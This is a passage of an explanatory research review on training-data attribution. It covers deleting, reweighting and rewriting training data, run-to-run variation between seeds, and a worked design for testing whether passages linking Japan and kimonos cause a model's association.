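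Sentences that named both subject and object made up only 0.61% of the text, but removing them caused almost half of that drop. The rest came from removing sentences that named the subject without the object. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned some facts from documents in which the subject and the object were in different sentences. Removing only sentences that contain both "Japan" and "kimono" would leave such documents in place.

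Even without any mention of the subject, accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher than for the model with no Persian training. Some of this gain probably came from English. The model answered 39.9% of questions correctly in Persian when it also answered them correctly in English, and 24.4% when it didn't. Removing Portuguese text about Brazilian coffee might likewise leave part of the association intact if the model was also trained on English.

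Oji and colleagues wrote 100 neutral sentences for each type of subject, such as people or cities, so that the model would still see the names. Accuracy was lower with these replacements than when they removed the original sentences without replacing them. They suggest that the repetition led the model to learn each name only shallowly, or that duplicated text made the model worse in general. But when they phrased the test as questions and answers, the version with neutral sentences did 2.9 points better than the version without them. Both the replacement text and the form of the test can therefore affect the result.

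Oji and colleagues left some very common subjects out of their study because sentences that mentioned Iran, China, Russia, Samsung or Microsoft contained about 6% of all the tokens. Removing every mention of Japan from an English corpus would be similarly drastic, and the resulting model might differ in many ways unrelated to kimonos.

### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting examples in fine-tuning

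Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so researchers can test more kinds of change. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learn to decline questions with no known answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They fine-tuned each model on 64,000 examples and used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their influence on this behaviour. They then altered 1,600 examples (2.5%) from the top or the bottom of the ranking and fine-tuned the original model again, with the data in the same order.

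According to the scores, deleting the top examples should make a model decline less often, and doubling their weight should make it decline more often. The actual effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Using other weights didn't help, and neither did altering twice as many examples.

Rewriting had a much stronger effect. Luo and colleagues kept the users' questions but replaced the answers with statements such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer". The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model then declined:

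| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top examples rewritten | Bottom examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Replacing the answers with ones that agreed to help had the opposite effect, and altering more examples made both effects stronger.

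For tracing, the weak result for deletion matters more than the strong result for rewriting. The model learns something new from a rewritten example, so the effect of rewriting doesn't show what the model learned from the original. If someone changed "kimono" to "poncho" in 1,600 passages about Japan and the model began to put Japanese people in ponchos, this would show that those passages are a good place to teach the model about clothing, but not that it had learned about kimonos from them. Luo and colleagues similarly say that rewriting does not test an influence score's prediction.

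Deletion can fail even when it removes far more data. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* on seven behaviours that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model showed after fine-tuning on 25,000 examples. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods identified as most responsible for each behaviour, and fine-tuned again. For every behaviour except refusing harmful requests, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings", but removing 10% of the data didn't stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid. Removing all the bold formatting from the examples didn't make the model use less of it.

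The methods worked when the researchers knew which data had caused the behavior. Rosser and Lee made a model give misaligned answers to 18.7% of test questions by training it on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones. Retraining without the 6,000 examples that a language model judged most suspicious lowered this to zero, while removing examples at random lowered it to 13.9%.

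They suspect that the Olmo model had already learned most of the seven behaviours before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced these behaviours, except for refusal. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint before mid-training. An investigator who deletes examples from one training stage and sees no change should therefore check whether the model had already learned the association before that stage.

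### Variation between training runs

A retrained model differs from the original even if nobody changes the data. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated stretches of training from the same checkpoint, with the same text in the same order, and got different results. They attribute this to small random differences in how the calculations run across many processors.

These differences can be large. Nadkarni and colleagues selected only exam questions that the original models had answered correctly, but in reruns on identical text, the models answered just 78% to 90% of them correctly. Someone who compared one run on altered data with the original model could mistake a drop of 10 or 20 points for an effect of the alteration. The right comparison is with reruns on the original data.

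Models trained from scratch also vary because the random seed sets their initial parameters and the order of the training text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared versions of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds. Their predictions became fairly similar for common words and for function words such as "the", but stayed further apart for rare words and for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare words, the predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start. "Kimono" is a fairly rare noun, so its probability may vary a lot from seed to seed.

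The models diverged sharply between steps 256 and 2,000, when they were starting to use context, and then slowly became more alike again. The larger models converged faster, while the smallest hardly converged at all. A test that ends during the early divergence could need more runs to detect the same effect.

*PolyPythias* (2025) released 45 additional Pythia training runs and found that training was highly consistent overall, though some runs were outliers. With only one run per version of the data, an investigator couldn't tell whether a difference came from the change in data or from an outlier run.

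Asking a model more test questions can't replace repeating the training run. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that all the questions put to one model share the randomness of its training run. If a run happens to give the model a weak link between Japan and kimonos, 100 differently worded prompts will probably all show a weak link. The paper describes averaging over five or more runs as common practice.

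Averaging also changes which effect is measured. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes the effect of data on a newly trained model, averaged over random variation, from its effect on one particular model. To study the second, a researcher has to hold all the randomness fixed and change only the data. The average is better for claims about what models in general learn from a corpus.

### Why removing one passage rarely shows anything

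Because thousands of similar passages can stand in for one another, an investigator may have to remove most of them to see a large effect. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 passages about what people wear in Japan, of which 6,000 mention kimonos and 4,000 mention other clothes, and the model's probability for "kimono" equals its share of the passages:

| Kimono passages removed | Probability of "kimono" | Change in log P |
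|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | −0.00007 |
| 600 (10%) | 57.4% | −0.04 |
| 3,000 (50%) | 42.9% | −0.34 |
| 5,400 (90%) | 13.0% | −1.53 |
| 5,940 (99%) | 1.5% | −3.70 |

Removing the first 3,000 passages has less effect than removing the 540 between the last two rows. A real model would probably lose less of the association at the bottom of the table, because it could still learn the link indirectly. But the general pattern helps explain why deleting a few per cent of the data can fail even if the deleted passages are relevant.

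A few copies of a passage can have little effect on a model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) added test questions and their answers to the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Four copies of each question raised the model's score on them by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. The model also forgot much of what it had seen early in training, so the same passage may have more effect if it appears late.

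Measuring the effect of single examples is possible for small models, but it takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) tested 50 training examples on GPT-2 small. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one example, for a total of 2,550 runs. For a common association, removing passages in groups of increasing size makes more sense, such as 50%, 90% and 100% of those that mention both concepts.

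### A test for Japan and kimonos

For a single country and product, an investigator could run the test as follows:

1. **Define the passages.** For example, take every training sequence that mentions both Japan and kimonos, including nicknames and other languages. Search every training stage that the test covers.
2. **Choose control pairs.** Japan and sushi would show whether the model has lost knowledge about Japan in general. Korea and the hanbok, a traditional Korean garment, would do the same for clothing. Brazil and coffee would show whether the model has become worse overall.
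3. **Prepare the versions of the corpus.** One is unaltered. In another, unrelated text of the same length replaces the target passages. In the random-removal control, the same kind of text replaces an equal number of random passages of similar length that don't mention both concepts. A stricter control would draw these from passages that mention only Japan or only kimonos, because removing the target passages also reduces how often each word appears.
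4. **Train several models on each version**, using the same set of at least five seeds.
5. **Measure the association strength** for every pair in every model, with several wordings, and average the wordings within each model. The number of models is then the sample size.

The main result is the difference between the models without the target passages and those without random passages. These invented figures show the association strength between Japan and kimonos, in natural logarithms:

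| Seed | Random passages removed | Target passages removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.6 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 3.7 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 3.8 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.5 | −1.2 |
| Mean | 4.8 | 3.7 | −1.1 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.29, so with five seeds the standard error is 0.29/√5 = 0.13. The 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction, from about −1.5 to −0.7. If the strength for Japan and sushi had also fallen, by 0.1 on average, the effect specific to kimonos would be about −1.0.

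In these figures, naming Japan makes "kimono" about 122 times as likely as under the baseline in the random-removal models, and about 40 times as likely in the models trained without the target passages. The passages therefore caused part of the association, but most models would still put a Japanese neighbour in a kimono far more often than a Brazilian one. The remaining link must have come from elsewhere, such as passages the search missed or the indirect routes described earlier. Retraining on a corpus with no mention of kimonos would show how much of the remaining link depends on the word itself.

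If the difference is close to zero, what the investigator can conclude depends on the width of the interval. An interval from −0.1 to 0.1 would rule out all but a small effect. With an interval from −1.5 to 1.5, the passages could still make "kimono" more than four times as likely, so the test would need more seeds. Sindlinger and colleagues' filtering experiment used only one pair of models for each property, so it can't provide such an interval.

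Training on three versions of the corpus with five seeds each requires 15 runs. With the smallest Olmicro model, this would take about two weeks on one machine with eight processors. The investigator should first check that a model this small has the association. Even if it does, the result may not hold for a larger model.

Testing several pairs in the same runs would require less training than testing each pair separately. Bordt and Pawelczyk fitted ten experiments into one training run on 210 billion tokens, altering 1.8% of the data in total, and reproduced results that other researchers had obtained in separate runs. They also developed a way to test beforehand whether experiments affect each other, by briefly training an existing checkpoint further, and found hardly any interaction among their ten. Japan with kimonos and Kenya with tea could probably share a run, but Japan with kimonos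 and Korea with kimonos should be tested separately, because removing the passages for one country would also change what the model learns about kimonos for the other.
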